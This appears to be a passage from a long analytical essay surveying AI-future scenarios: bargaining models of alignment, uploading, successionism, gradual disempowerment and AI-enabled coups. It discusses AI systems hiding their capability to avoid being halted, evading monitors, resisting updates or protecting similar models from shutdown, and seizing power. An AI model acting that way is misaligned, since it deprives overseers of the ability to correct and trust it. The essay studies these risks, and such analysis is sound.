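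People also have to know how capable the AI is. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, every such AI that wants to continue has a reason to look weaker than it is, provided that it loses little by hiding and hiding usually works. This is true even of well-meaning AIs, so concealment in the model is not evidence of bad aims. Mohseni therefore advises against deciding to halt an AI based on capability alone.

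Alignment could also disappear as AI systems are copied and replaced. Suppose aligned AIs leave people 10 per cent of the resources, misaligned AIs leave nothing, and AIs spread faster when they keep more. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take half of what they have, the average penalty is 25 per cent. That is more than the 10 per cent aligned AIs give up, so misaligned AIs die out. If monitors catch only one in ten, the average penalty falls to 5 per cent and misaligned AIs replace the aligned ones.

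Using AIs as the monitors adds a tipping point. If the detection rate starts at the same one in two and falls in proportion to the number of misaligned AIs, the aligned AIs recover from any setback that leaves fewer than 60 per cent misaligned. Above that level, too few honest monitors remain for the aligned AIs to recover.

Real AI systems do not multiply simply by acquiring resources, because companies decide which to copy and which to retire. Mohseni counts these decisions as penalties, along with customers leaving a bad product. The result then depends on whether developers and customers can recognise a misaligned AI and are willing to give it up, which they might not be if it made them more money.

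Being needed protects people only if the AI cannot replace them with cheaper suppliers. If several identical groups can supply what it needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would if bargaining failed. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls an essential supply, such as computing power. That group needs no alignment from the AI until θ passes 0.92, but everyone else already needs an alignment of 0.81 when θ is 0.5. The gap arises because the example assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose. If they matched the controlling group in both respects, they would also need no alignment when θ is 0.5. Controlling computing power might therefore keep some people powerful without protecting the rest, who would depend on how the controllers treated them.

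### Must an AI always want more?

The claim that alignment must become nearly perfect depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. The premise is that as an AI becomes more capable, the value it places on an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value people place on that unit. Many open-ended goals might work like this. For example, an AI that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible could always use another computer.

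But the premise depends partly on how the AI weighs its aims. Human welfare in the model can never exceed 1, while the AI's output grows with its capability. If α is fixed, human welfare therefore counts for less and less relative to the AI's own goal as the AI becomes more capable. If the AI instead judged its success by the fraction of its potential it had achieved, the minimum alignment in the example would stay at about 0.14 however capable it became.

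Mohseni tested both versions, with and without insatiable goals, on 16,384 combinations of the other quantities. With insatiable goals, 42 per cent of the combinations required an alignment of at least 0.9, while none did without them. Exchange alone was enough in about 37 per cent of combinations in both versions. The need for near-perfect alignment therefore comes almost entirely from the premise that goals are insatiable. The percentages reflect the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

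The required alignment also depends on human productivity. If s grew as fast as κ, people would need an ever smaller share, and the required alignment would stay below 1. In the example, it would remain at 0.73 for an AI with nearly all the bargaining power. Mohseni doubts this could continue forever, because people need some land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

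Barnett is more hopeful about an AI that no longer needs people. He agrees that people would become easier to harm as they lost influence, but argues that harming them would also become less useful. Hunter-gatherers today are rarely an obstacle to anyone else's goals, so few people have a reason to work against them. More people would have a reason if hunter-gatherers controlled the world's governments.

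Mohseni accepts part of this. If an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from people, people would lose nothing when bargaining failed (δ = 0) and would keep their old standard of living. They would live alongside the AI rather than as its partners. But an AI could make people poorer without any hostility, by outbidding them for land and energy. Barnett's example shows that a weak group's influence is seldom worth fighting over, but others may still want the group's land, which is how many hunter-gatherers lost theirs.

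The reader who criticised Barnett's post also argued that a bargain with a much stronger AI could amount to extortion. An AI might demand money in return for not releasing a disease, and then demand more. The terms would get worse as people had less to offer and became less able to resist. Barnett thought people would still end up no worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth. He expected them to get at least a comfortable retirement, though he admitted that he had not fully defended this claim. Mohseni's model is a reason to doubt it, because new wealth makes a comfortable retirement affordable but gives an uncaring AI no reason to pay for it.

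People may also want more than resources. If they value being able to correct the AI, it must care enough to accept correction, even if its goals are modest. Suppose that control has a 30 per cent weight in people's welfare, that full control would let them correct the AI half the time, and that the AI has achieved 60 per cent of its goal. Mohseni's formula then requires an alignment of at least 0.5. If full control let people correct the AI every time, the requirement would rise to 0.67, because the AI would give up more by accepting oversight.

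### A model in which partnership lasts

Chakraborty (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*. In this model, people and AI systems develop together. AI meets people's needs for memory, prediction and physical help, and people meet its needs for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. Chakraborty combines safety, mutual usefulness, reversibility and the AI's freedom to develop into one score, subtracts a penalty for conflict, and assumes that society always moves in the direction that raises the score fastest.

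Chakraborty proves that society will settle into a single stable state, wherever it starts, if the forces that restrain it are stronger than the feedback between people and AI. Those forces are governance, the penalty for conflict and a built-in damping that acts on the condition of both people and AI systems. More governance makes this requirement easier to meet.

In a simplified simulation, 52.5 per cent of 1,225 starting points led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to domination by AI and 7 per cent to a state in which neither side benefited much. The proof allows only one final state, so it cannot apply to this simulation. With the standard settings, the simulated society scored 0.991 on an index of coexistence. It scored 0.320 without governance, when AI came to dominate, and 0.352 with too much governance, which held back AI's development. Chakraborty describes the simulations as tests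 of the model's logic, not measurements of real societies.

Chakraborty's proof of stability assumes much of what is in dispute. In the model, society always moves towards a higher shared score and no member would gain by lowering it, whereas Mohseni's AI pursues its own payoff. The model also assumes that governance restrains AI, so nobody has to detect a misaligned AI or penalise it. Chakraborty acknowledges that the model leaves out strategic adaptation, hidden information and deliberate deception. A stable state may still be a bad one, and the proof doesn't compare people's welfare with what they had before AI.

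The most important difference is that AI keeps needing people in Chakraborty's model, while Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. Neither derives this from more basic assumptions. If θ stayed at 0.5 in Mohseni's example, exchange could benefit both sides at any level of capability. In Chakraborty's simulation, starting with highly developed AI usually led to domination, even when governance was also strong at the start. The two models therefore differ more on whether AI will keep needing people than on what happens when it gets far ahead.

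Mohseni names two developments that would end AI's need for people: AI that can do all human work, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing, from raw materials to finished machines. New tasks for people might keep appearing and delay this indefinitely. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires people, as well as AI's capabilities.

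## Could people merge with machines or be succeeded by them?

Any partnership leaves people vulnerable if the stronger side stops needing them or caring about them. Some writers would avoid this risk by ending the division between people and machines. People could become machines themselves or accept machines as their descendants.

### Four options

Chalmers sees four options for people in a world with AIs more intelligent than they are:

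- Extinction: people die out.
- Isolation: people survive but have little or nothing to do with the AIs, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world.
- Inferiority: people share a world with the AIs and are inferior to them.
- Integration: people become superintelligent themselves.

He argues for integration mainly by criticizing the other three options. Extinction is obviously bad for the people concerned, and isolation would cut people off from progress elsewhere. Inferiority might not work because the AIs would think so much faster than humans. He also expects it to make human lives less significant, even if the AIs cared above all about human happiness.

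Some people who build AI are more resigned to being inferior to it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone at a large AI company who expects an AI to rule people permanently and hopes it will be benevolent. He did not prefer this outcome but thought it much better than everyone dying. Chalmers's objection is partly a matter of taste, since many people already live happily among others who are better than them at nearly everything.

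Integration could start with improving the living brain, or with uploading a person's mind to a computer and improving the copy. Chalmers thinks that people who wanted to match the speed of machines would eventually have to give up their biological brains altogether.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complains that the public debate confuses a singularity of machines, in which the new superintelligence is artificial, with a singularity of enhanced humans, in which it belongs to people who have merged their biology with technology. Eden borrows the philosopher David Pearce's question "Will our successors be our descendants?" and describes the two singularities as being in a race.

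AI is well ahead of the technology for merging people with machines. It has proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while nobody has uploaded a human brain. People could still merge with machines later, because they might build superintelligent AI first and then use it to enhance themselves.

Eden describes the machine version as often dystopian and the human version as usually utopian, but whether the human version is utopian depends on who gets the enhancements. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a gathering in New York where a biologist looked forward to merging with AI and said that only a select group would make the transition. Everyone else would then face a far more capable party, as in the two-sided framing, but one that had once been human.

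### Would an uploaded person survive?

Chalmers describes three main kinds of uploading. In the destructive kind, technicians might freeze a brain, slice it, record its neurons and connections layer by layer, and build a computer model from the record. In the gradual kind, tiny devices would each learn to imitate a neuron and then take its place. The nondestructive kind would scan a living brain, without harming it, in enough detail to copy it. Chalmers did not see the technology for this coming soon.

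Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be conscious, which matters to anyone considering becoming one. Some think that only living tissue can be conscious. Others, called functionalists, think consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever the parts are made of.

Chalmers defends the functionalist view by imagining a gradual upload in which each artificial part does exactly what the old neuron did. The person would behave as before and keep saying that nothing had changed. If the finished upload had no consciousness, it must have either vanished at a single replacement or faded along the way. If it vanished, replacing one neuron, or even part of one, would have ended a full inner life. If it faded, the person would at some point have seen only in black and white, for example, while sincerely reporting bright colours. Chalmers finds both very hard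 to believe, so he concludes that consciousness would remain throughout.

The argument is persuasive but not conclusive. It assumes that an artificial part can do everything a neuron does that affects thought. People can also be badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, a rare result of brain damage, are blind but insist that they can see. But their brains are not working normally, whereas the brains of Chalmers's uploads would work normally.

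Even a conscious upload might not be the original person. Chalmers argues that the original person survives, using the example of a man called Dave whose doctors replace 1 per cent of his brain with equivalent circuits every month.

1. Replacing 1 per cent of a brain does not turn one person into another, so Dave is the same person each month as he was the month before.
2. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C.
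3. After 100 months, the wholly artificial Dave is therefore the original Dave.

A critic who rejects the first step has to say which replacement killed Dave. The doctors could also replace one neuron at a time, and people lose single neurons without dying. If Dave survives the process over 100 months, it is hard to see why he would not survive it over a few hours or minutes. An instant upload then seems to be only the limiting case of speeding it up.

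The main objection starts from an upload that leaves Dave's original brain intact, creating two people whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave would presumably keep Dave's house and friends, and DigiDave would look like a copy. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, killing BioDave should not turn DigiDave into Dave. Uploading that destroys the brain would therefore kill Dave and leave something like a digital twin.

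Both arguments have replies. Some philosophers hold that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely, so DigiDave would be Dave only if BioDave were gone. This makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to another body, which many find odd. Derek Parfit's work suggests instead that Dave could survive as both in the sense that matters, even though the two are no longer one person. Critics of the gradual argument can say that the intermediate stages are what preserve Dave. A ship can remain the same ship while its crew replaces the planks one by one, but an identical ship built from scratch is a new one. They can also say that survival comes in degrees, and that Dave survives a little less each month.

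Chalmers leans towards optimism about uploading. He would hesitate before a destructive upload but is reasonably confident that people would survive a gradual one. Professional philosophers are divided. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, 38 per cent leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teletransporter that rebuilt the body from new matter, and 31 per cent towards the view that it would kill them. Respondents were first asked about uploading in the 2020 edition, and just over half leaned towards death and about a quarter towards survival. If that majority is right, uploading would replace people with machines that remember being them, rather than integrate people with machines.

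### The slow human part

Yampolskiy's objection applies to people who keep their brains and connect them to an AI. Yampolskiy argues that such a combination might do well at first, but the AI would keep improving and the brain would not. The brain would become "nothing but a bottleneck", and sooner or later the system would exclude it, either openly or in practice. For example, if the AI needed a minute to make a plan and the person needed an hour to approve it, the pair would take 61 minutes to do what the AI could do alone in one.

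This assumes the person is there to add speed or insight, but they might instead be there to decide what the system is for. Company owners are usually slower and less expert than their staff combined, but that doesn't make them useless. If the person checked only one plan in a thousand, the average delay would fall from an hour to 3.6 seconds. The pair would then be only 6 per cent slower than the AI alone, but the other 999 plans would go ahead unchecked.

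How much control the person keeps therefore matters more than how closely person and machine are connected. *Cognition spaces* (2026) distinguishes hybrids in which the human can still monitor, interpret and restrain the combined system from equally close hybrids in which that control has weakened. It warns that people and AI developing together may not form a stable joint individual, and that people could become dependent on the AI or lose their autonomy.

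Whether the slower human partner is removed also depends on who decides. That person has no reason to leave the pair, but a company losing business to faster rivals has a reason to remove them. Yampolskiy's prediction is therefore most plausible where competition is fierce and no law requires a human to be involved.

Yampolskiy concedes in a footnote that genetic enhancement or uploading might solve the problem, but says it would replace humanity with what is essentially a different species. That may be true, but it is a separate objection. If gradual uploading preserves the person, someone could leave the human species without dying, and many people might care more about surviving than about remaining *Homo sapiens*.

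### Tying an AI's identity to a person

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes a looser union in which people and AIs keep separate bodies but share part of their identities. He thinks of an identity as a pattern of information, such as memories, values and relationships, that several beings can carry to different degrees. An AI that follows this theory tries to maximise

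S = Σ c × w,

where w is the wellbeing of each being and c, its connectedness, is the share of the AI's own pattern that it carries. If several beings carry the same piece, they split the credit for it. An ordinary fact that millions of models know therefore counts for almost nothing, and a memory that only two beings share counts for a lot.

Hendrycks calls the practical programme "identity engineering". An AI that spent years working with one person would build up a private history with them, and part of its pattern would then exist in that person. It would protect the person for the same reason it protected itself. A model that treats hundreds of millions of users alike has no such tie to any of them, so Hendrycks regards personalisation as a safety measure. He regards privacy as one too, because a shared history stops being special once a company feeds it back into a model that serves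 everyone.

One test of the proposal is what its formula implies when the person dies. Suppose an AI's pattern has ten equal pieces. The AI alone carries six, the person alone carries one, and both carry the other three.

| | AI's share | Person's share | S if both have a wellbeing of 1 | S if the person's wellbeing is only 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alive | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.875 |
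| Person dead | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The person carries a quarter of the AI's pattern, but the AI loses only a tenth when they die, because it then gets full credit for the pieces they shared. If the AI had also recorded the last piece, it would lose nothing. If the person were unhappy, the AI would be slightly better off without them. By the same formula, it would do better still to make the person happy, but only if it gave up little to do so.

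This example covers a single moment. Over time, a living person produces new experiences to share and preserves parts of the pattern if the AI's hardware fails. Hendrycks also recognises that connectedness does not measure how bad it would be to lose a particular carrier, and he offers an optional version of the formula that gives extra protection to carriers who would be hard to reconstruct. But the better an AI's records of a person, the easier that person might be to reconstruct. The tie is therefore weakest for an AI with a perfect memory, which is also the kind most able to build up a long shared history.

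Even if an AI's tie to a person lasted, its concern could be too narrow. In Hendrycks's illustrative estimates for a typical person, a close AI companion has a connectedness of 0.070, compared with 0.093 for a spouse and about 0.007 for all the strangers in the world together. If an AI weighted people the same way, a benefit to its own person would count about ten times as much as giving the same benefit to all eight billion strangers, so such an AI might loyally serve a dictator.

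Hendrycks expects AIs with ties to different people to unite against any attack on humanity, since each would be defending part of itself. He adds that an AI that discarded weaker partners would lose the trust of other AIs. Both effects would help, but the alliance would work only if the AIs with personal ties were strong enough to stop the rest. An AI that runs weapons or power stations may have no human companion.

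Whether AIs would form such ties is also uncertain. Hendrycks cites experiments in which models favoured systems that resembled them and acted to protect similar models from being shut down. This is some evidence that AIs can care about things beyond themselves, but in these experiments they cared about other AIs. Attachment is easier to produce in people. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) argues that giving a personalised agent the marks of an identity makes people feel connected to it, whatever its developer intended. It also discusses the charge that companion apps exploit loneliness to keep people using them. A company can profit from a user's attachment to an AI even if the AI feels nothing for the user.

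The company can also replace the AI with a new model. According to Hendrycks, an AI with strong ties would accept updates that preserved its memories and character but strongly resist updates that erased them. He reasonably considers this a smaller danger than an AI that resists every shutdown, but such resistance would still make the AI harder to correct if its character was the problem.

Finally, people die, and new AIs overtake old ones. Hendrycks hopes that each generation will preserve the one before, and perhaps restore its members from archives, because it will want the same treatment when it becomes obsolete. This gives a reason only to AIs that expect to become obsolete, and a singleton that could keep improving itself might not expect that.

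### Machines as heirs

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the classic case for succession in *Mind Children* (1988). He regarded intelligent robots as humanity's offspring, which would inherit its culture instead of its genes and eventually outgrow their parents. The same book describes a robot surgeon that uploads a patient's brain layer by layer, so the ideas of merger and succession have been linked since at least 1988. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, replied that the robots "would in no sense be our children" and that humanity might well be lost along the way.

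Merging with machines and being succeeded by them can both lead to a world without biological humans. Torres (2026) points out in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people in Silicon Valley reject succession by separate AIs but still want "posthumans" to replace the biological species, provided that these posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Whether a planet of uploads would be any better for people alive today than a planet of AIs depends on whether an upload is the same person as the human it was made from.

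Defenders of succession set different conditions for calling it good. Dan Faggella, who organised the New York symposium in September 2025, compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch. He thinks that if machines could carry the flame further and have richer experiences than people can imagine, people should perhaps let them. Shapiro (2026), a former believer, describes Faggella's view in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* as a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Chin and colleagues note that Faggella is nevertheless among the successionists who oppose human torment and destruction. One researcher from a major AI company set a much weaker condition, telling Vox that he would accept human extinction because AIs learn from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

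Others emphasise survival in space. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, found four speakers who said that machines could carry Earth's life and humanity's legacy to other worlds. This is a good reason to send machines into space, but not a reason for anyone on Earth to make way for them.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts that successionist views will spread because AI risk is painful to think about, and seeing human replacement as heroic or inevitable brings relief. That might explain why these views are popular, but it has no bearing on whether they are right.

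Faggella's case fails if the machines are not conscious, because replacing people would then put out the flame. Chalmers's argument about gradual replacement helps only with machines that reproduce the organisation of a human brain. A language model is organised very differently, so the argument does not show that it is conscious, however intelligent it becomes. Since nobody has an instrument that detects consciousness, and extinction would be permanent, even a committed successionist has good reason to wait.

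If the machines were conscious and happy, anyone who judges a world by its total wellbeing might have to prefer a vast population of AIs to a much smaller human one, even if each AI's life was barely worth living. Hendrycks uses his formula to resist this conclusion. If the AIs shared only a tenth of a community's pattern, such as its language and common knowledge, their combined weight could never exceed a tenth, however many there were. They would also take some of that weight from existing members, so adding barely happy AIs would lower the total.

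But Faggella's successors would be blissful, and adding AIs happier than people would raise Hendrycks's total. If those AIs also carried the community's whole history and culture, his formula could favour the replacement he wants to prevent. Hendrycks replies that each living being is the fullest carrier of its own pattern, but that would stop being true once something else had recorded the rest of the pattern.

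In Tegmark's descendants scenario, people find succession by machines acceptable because they consent to it. But it would be hard to know whether people had really made up their own minds, because a machine capable enough to be a worthy successor would probably also be very persuasive. Their consent would also not cover those who refused, however many agreed.

Some successionists regard opposition to being replaced as prejudice. According to Vox, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for not wanting digital minds to take over. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) acknowledges the appeal of this view, since humanity's record is poor and standing in the way of something better can look selfish, but concludes that people should not abdicate. A person can object to being replaced without thinking that humans are superior. It would be wrong to kill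 someone to make room for a happier person of the same species, and the victim could say so without prejudice. Even Moravec's comparison with children supports this, because children normally inherit after their parents have died and do not hasten their deaths.

The case for creating such machines is therefore separate from the case for removing people, which is much weaker. Earth receives less than a billionth of the energy the Sun gives out, so successors able to spread through space could leave the whole planet to people and give up almost nothing.

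## What can happen if no machine ever seizes power?

People could lose their say over the future even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. They could also keep that say because nobody built a machine able to take it, either by choice or because the technology fell short.

### Economies, states and cultures that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give two reasons why economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well. People deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought to run, so they have to keep people fed, educated and more or less willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

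If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, companies and governments would no longer depend on people to do it. People would also be less able to steer these institutions deliberately, since a strike achieves little when nobody needs the strikers' work. This could happen without any AI wanting power or disobeying anyone, as long as companies, officials and customers kept choosing the better or cheaper option.

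In the United States, about 60 per cent of economic output goes to pay for labour, and household spending accounts for about 70 per cent of demand. People can reliably buy coffee because thousands of strangers earn a living by supplying it, and they can pay for it because someone else wants the work they do. If AI did most of the work, most income would go to whoever owned the AI, and businesses would make what those owners or other AIs wanted. When earlier machines took over single tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, people moved to work that machines could not do, but AI may be able to do the new work as well.

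Competition would push companies the same way, since human checks slow a firm down. Employers also pay a minimum wage, payroll taxes and the cost of meeting safety rules for a human worker, but face few equivalent costs for an AI. People have less reason to train for a job they expect a machine to do soon, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire instead.

Workers might get little warning before their wages collapse. In a simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before machines can do everything. Workers could therefore earn more for years while losing most of their bargaining power.

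Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need helped push states to become more responsive to their citizens. In countries that live on oil revenue, rulers need little from most citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position, and could also use AI to do its policing. But Norway has enormous oil revenues and is still a democracy. Strong institutions can apparently survive when the state has little need for its citizens' taxes, at least while it needs those citizens for other things.

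Culture is harder to picture without people, because beliefs and customs have always needed people to keep them going. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AIs wrote, recommended and read much of what circulated, an idea could spread without doing people any good.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and this text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. The harm was small, and the case is weak evidence of a culture without people, because people did most of the spreading.

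### Richer but with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may live better than ever but make a shrinking share of the decisions. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but little influence over the countries around them. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food, energy or land, although entertainment might cost almost nothing.

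When the human share of income shrinks, people can end up able to buy less of some things even if their income rises. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while the human share of income falls from 100 per cent to 2 per cent. People's total income would double, and they could buy twice as much of anything whose price had not changed. But if the price of land rose as fast as the economy, their whole income would buy only a fiftieth as much land as before.

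People who owned shares in AI companies might expect to keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed rich, however, so the example is better evidence that shareholders could lose influence than that their living standards could fall.

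### How one loss leads to another

Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, so each system might keep the others in check, but they can also influence one another in harmful ways. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking. A company that earned more by replacing people with AI could spend some of the money lobbying for rules that let it replace more of them.

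Solving one problem can also create another. If people lost their wages, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on the government for money, and the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Voters could demand more direct control over the government, but this would help less if AI-made media had shaped what they wanted. Restricting such media would give the government more power over what voters read.

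*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a useful test for any claim that people would lose power permanently. Anyone who makes it should explain why the available ways of correcting the problem would fail. Kulveit and colleagues answer that strikes, tax revolts and uprisings work because somebody needs the people involved. A country could refuse to let AI replace its people, but it might then fall behind countries that allowed it.

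This answer is convincing for strikes but less so for elections. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Votes could therefore protect people long after their labour had lost its value, as long as officials, judges and soldiers kept upholding election results. If AI did those jobs too, that protection would depend on whose instructions the AI followed.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring gradual disempowerment, for instance by tracking AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They also suggest taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and developing AI delegates to represent people in processes too fast for them to follow. But the more such rules cost, the more companies gain by evading them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has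 a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this account describes society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Its feedback loops only make things worse, whereas people usually notice what is happening to them and fight back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than these workers were. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI.

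Jedlička can imagine society dividing into "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and a resistance movement of people who have lost work or independence because of it. The outcome would also vary by region. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls companies more tightly, so a single worldwide decline is unlikely.

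Expectations alone could change events. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect superintelligence might react strongly enough to change how companies develop it, or to prevent it. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" and stresses that it could come before any technological breakthrough.

Jedlička qualifies these objections with large concessions. The machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect, Jedlička accepts, and protests against AI are still too small to stop it. Gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest broke out. If the authorities suppressed it, they might strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently. Jedlička also does not rule out an attempted takeover by AI, and warns that past societies' apparent success in correcting their mistakes might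 reflect survivorship bias.

The delay matters a good deal because people would lose leverage once AI had taken over the factories and the army. The Luddites lost, but later generations of workers won the vote and shorter hours partly because factories and armies needed them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to help governments stop protests before they grow. Jedlička therefore makes a good case that the decline would not be smooth, but a weaker case that people would stop it.

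The wage projection gives some reason for hope. If wages collapse before machines can do everything, there will be a period when people have a serious grievance and employers still need some of them. How long it lasts would depend on how quickly AI learned the remaining tasks.

### Rule by a few people

Even if AI stays under human control, whoever controls it could use it against other people. A ruler could order AI police to put down a revolt, for example. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that aligned AGI would bring catastrophic risks of its own, because whoever controlled it would have unparalleled power, and "plausibly, no human can be trusted with that amount of power".

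The forum post *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* quotes the researcher Tom Davidson's comparison of simple stories of an AI takeover and a coup. Both begin with people developing superhuman AI. In the takeover, the AI is misaligned, wants power, and seizes it for itself. In the coup, a small group controls the AI, which seizes power for that group. Solving the alignment problem would prevent the takeover but could make the coup easier, because the plotters need an AI that does what they tell it.

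Seizing a country has always required many people's help. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and officials can work slowly. Political scientists therefore model coups as coordination games, in which each officer wants to join only if enough others will. In December 1989, the Romanian army first fired on protesters and then changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu's government fell within days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a dictator would no longer need this cooperation if loyal AI could perform the state's key functions. The plotters might be foreign enemies, people at the companies that built the military's AI, or sitting leaders who wanted to escape the limits on their power.

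Power could also concentrate without a coup. Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought stressed gradual causes in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. According to *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, the central cause is that AI lets capital replace labour, and far fewer people own substantial capital than can work. Competition between AI companies would not solve this, because even if the profits went to chip makers or businesses that use AI, they would still go to owners. Free models that anyone can download would help only partly, because running them at scale takes chips and data centres that a few companies control. As Mohseni's bargaining model suggested, people who control what AI needs can do well while everyone else does badly.

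The post uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political. Different people often hold these kinds of power. A senior FBI official, for instance, may find it hard to become very rich or famous. AI that could write propaganda, run businesses, fight and administer might let one owner acquire all four.

A small lead could also grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that if growth keeps speeding up, whoever is ahead gets proportionally further ahead, even when everyone follows the same path. Suppose country A's output is 1 divided by the number of years left until some date, and country B's output is always what A's was a year earlier. A's output is 10% higher than B's when ten years are left, and twice B's when one year is left.

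| Years left for A | Years left for B | A's output compared with B's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 2 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 times |

If both grew at the same constant percentage rate, A's relative advantage would stay the same. Output cannot become infinite, so A's final advantage would depend on how long growth kept accelerating. People who expect an intelligence explosion predict this accelerating growth, so those who doubt the explosion should also doubt that a small lead would turn into domination.

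### Could a dictatorship last for ever?

Dictators grow old, their heirs quarrel, and their generals become ambitious. AI would help dictators with some of these problems. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that the goals built into AI throughout the economy, government and military would become the main force shaping the future, so the few people who chose those goals could end up making all the important decisions. The goals could also stay in place after those people die.

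Still, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is right that concentrated power is not enough to show that people have lost power permanently. The rulers could fall out with one another, and other countries could oppose them. They would also need each new AI model to keep obeying them, possibly for centuries. A permanent human dictatorship therefore depends on an extremely good solution to the alignment problem, better than most work on AI safety aims for. Without one, the dictatorship's own machines might take over.

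Several proposed safeguards are meant to restore the need for cooperation. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* suggests that AI should need approval from several people before it does anything momentous, and that outsiders should audit it for signs that someone has taken control of it. AI systems with different allegiances could also monitor one another. Hadshar favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI, so that a president, for example, could not easily outwit the courts and the legislature.

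The post also proposes AI that puts the law ahead of its operator's orders, making it more like a soldier who refuses an illegal order. But such an AI would sometimes have to overrule the person in charge, which is what people worried about a machine takeover want to prevent. It would also offer little protection against rulers who changed the law before giving the order.

### AI as a normal technology

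People would run much less risk of either outcome if AI never became capable enough to replace them. Newport (2026) argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that making language models bigger will not be nearly enough. He thinks people invoke recursive self-improvement to avoid discussing the technical details. He wrote this in September 2026, and the AI proofs on unique games and matrix multiplication and the *TasteVal* result on choosing experiments all came within the next three months. These results are not superintelligence, but they make it harder to dismiss the idea that AI could supply some of the missing innovations itself.

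A more careful version of the sceptical case accepts that AI will become far more capable but questions how quickly it will change society. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set it out in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Normal technologies can still be important, and they include electricity and the internet among them. They offer this view as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. Their prediction, like the replacement doctrine, involves no sudden transfer of power, but they expect people to supervise AI instead of letting it replace them.

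"AI as Normal Technology" mainly argues that inventing AI methods, developing products and deciding to use them are separate stages, each with its own limit on speed. It therefore predicts that the largest effects will take decades. Suppose a medical technique would normally take ten years to invent and twenty to spread through hospitals. If AI invented it in one year, the whole process would still take twenty-one years instead of thirty.

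Software has much lower barriers to rapid change. One achievement that Genewein and colleagues list is the conversion of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Hospitals and power stations will probably change more slowly, but AI companies consist largely of people writing software, so the barriers are lowest where recursive self-improvement would begin.

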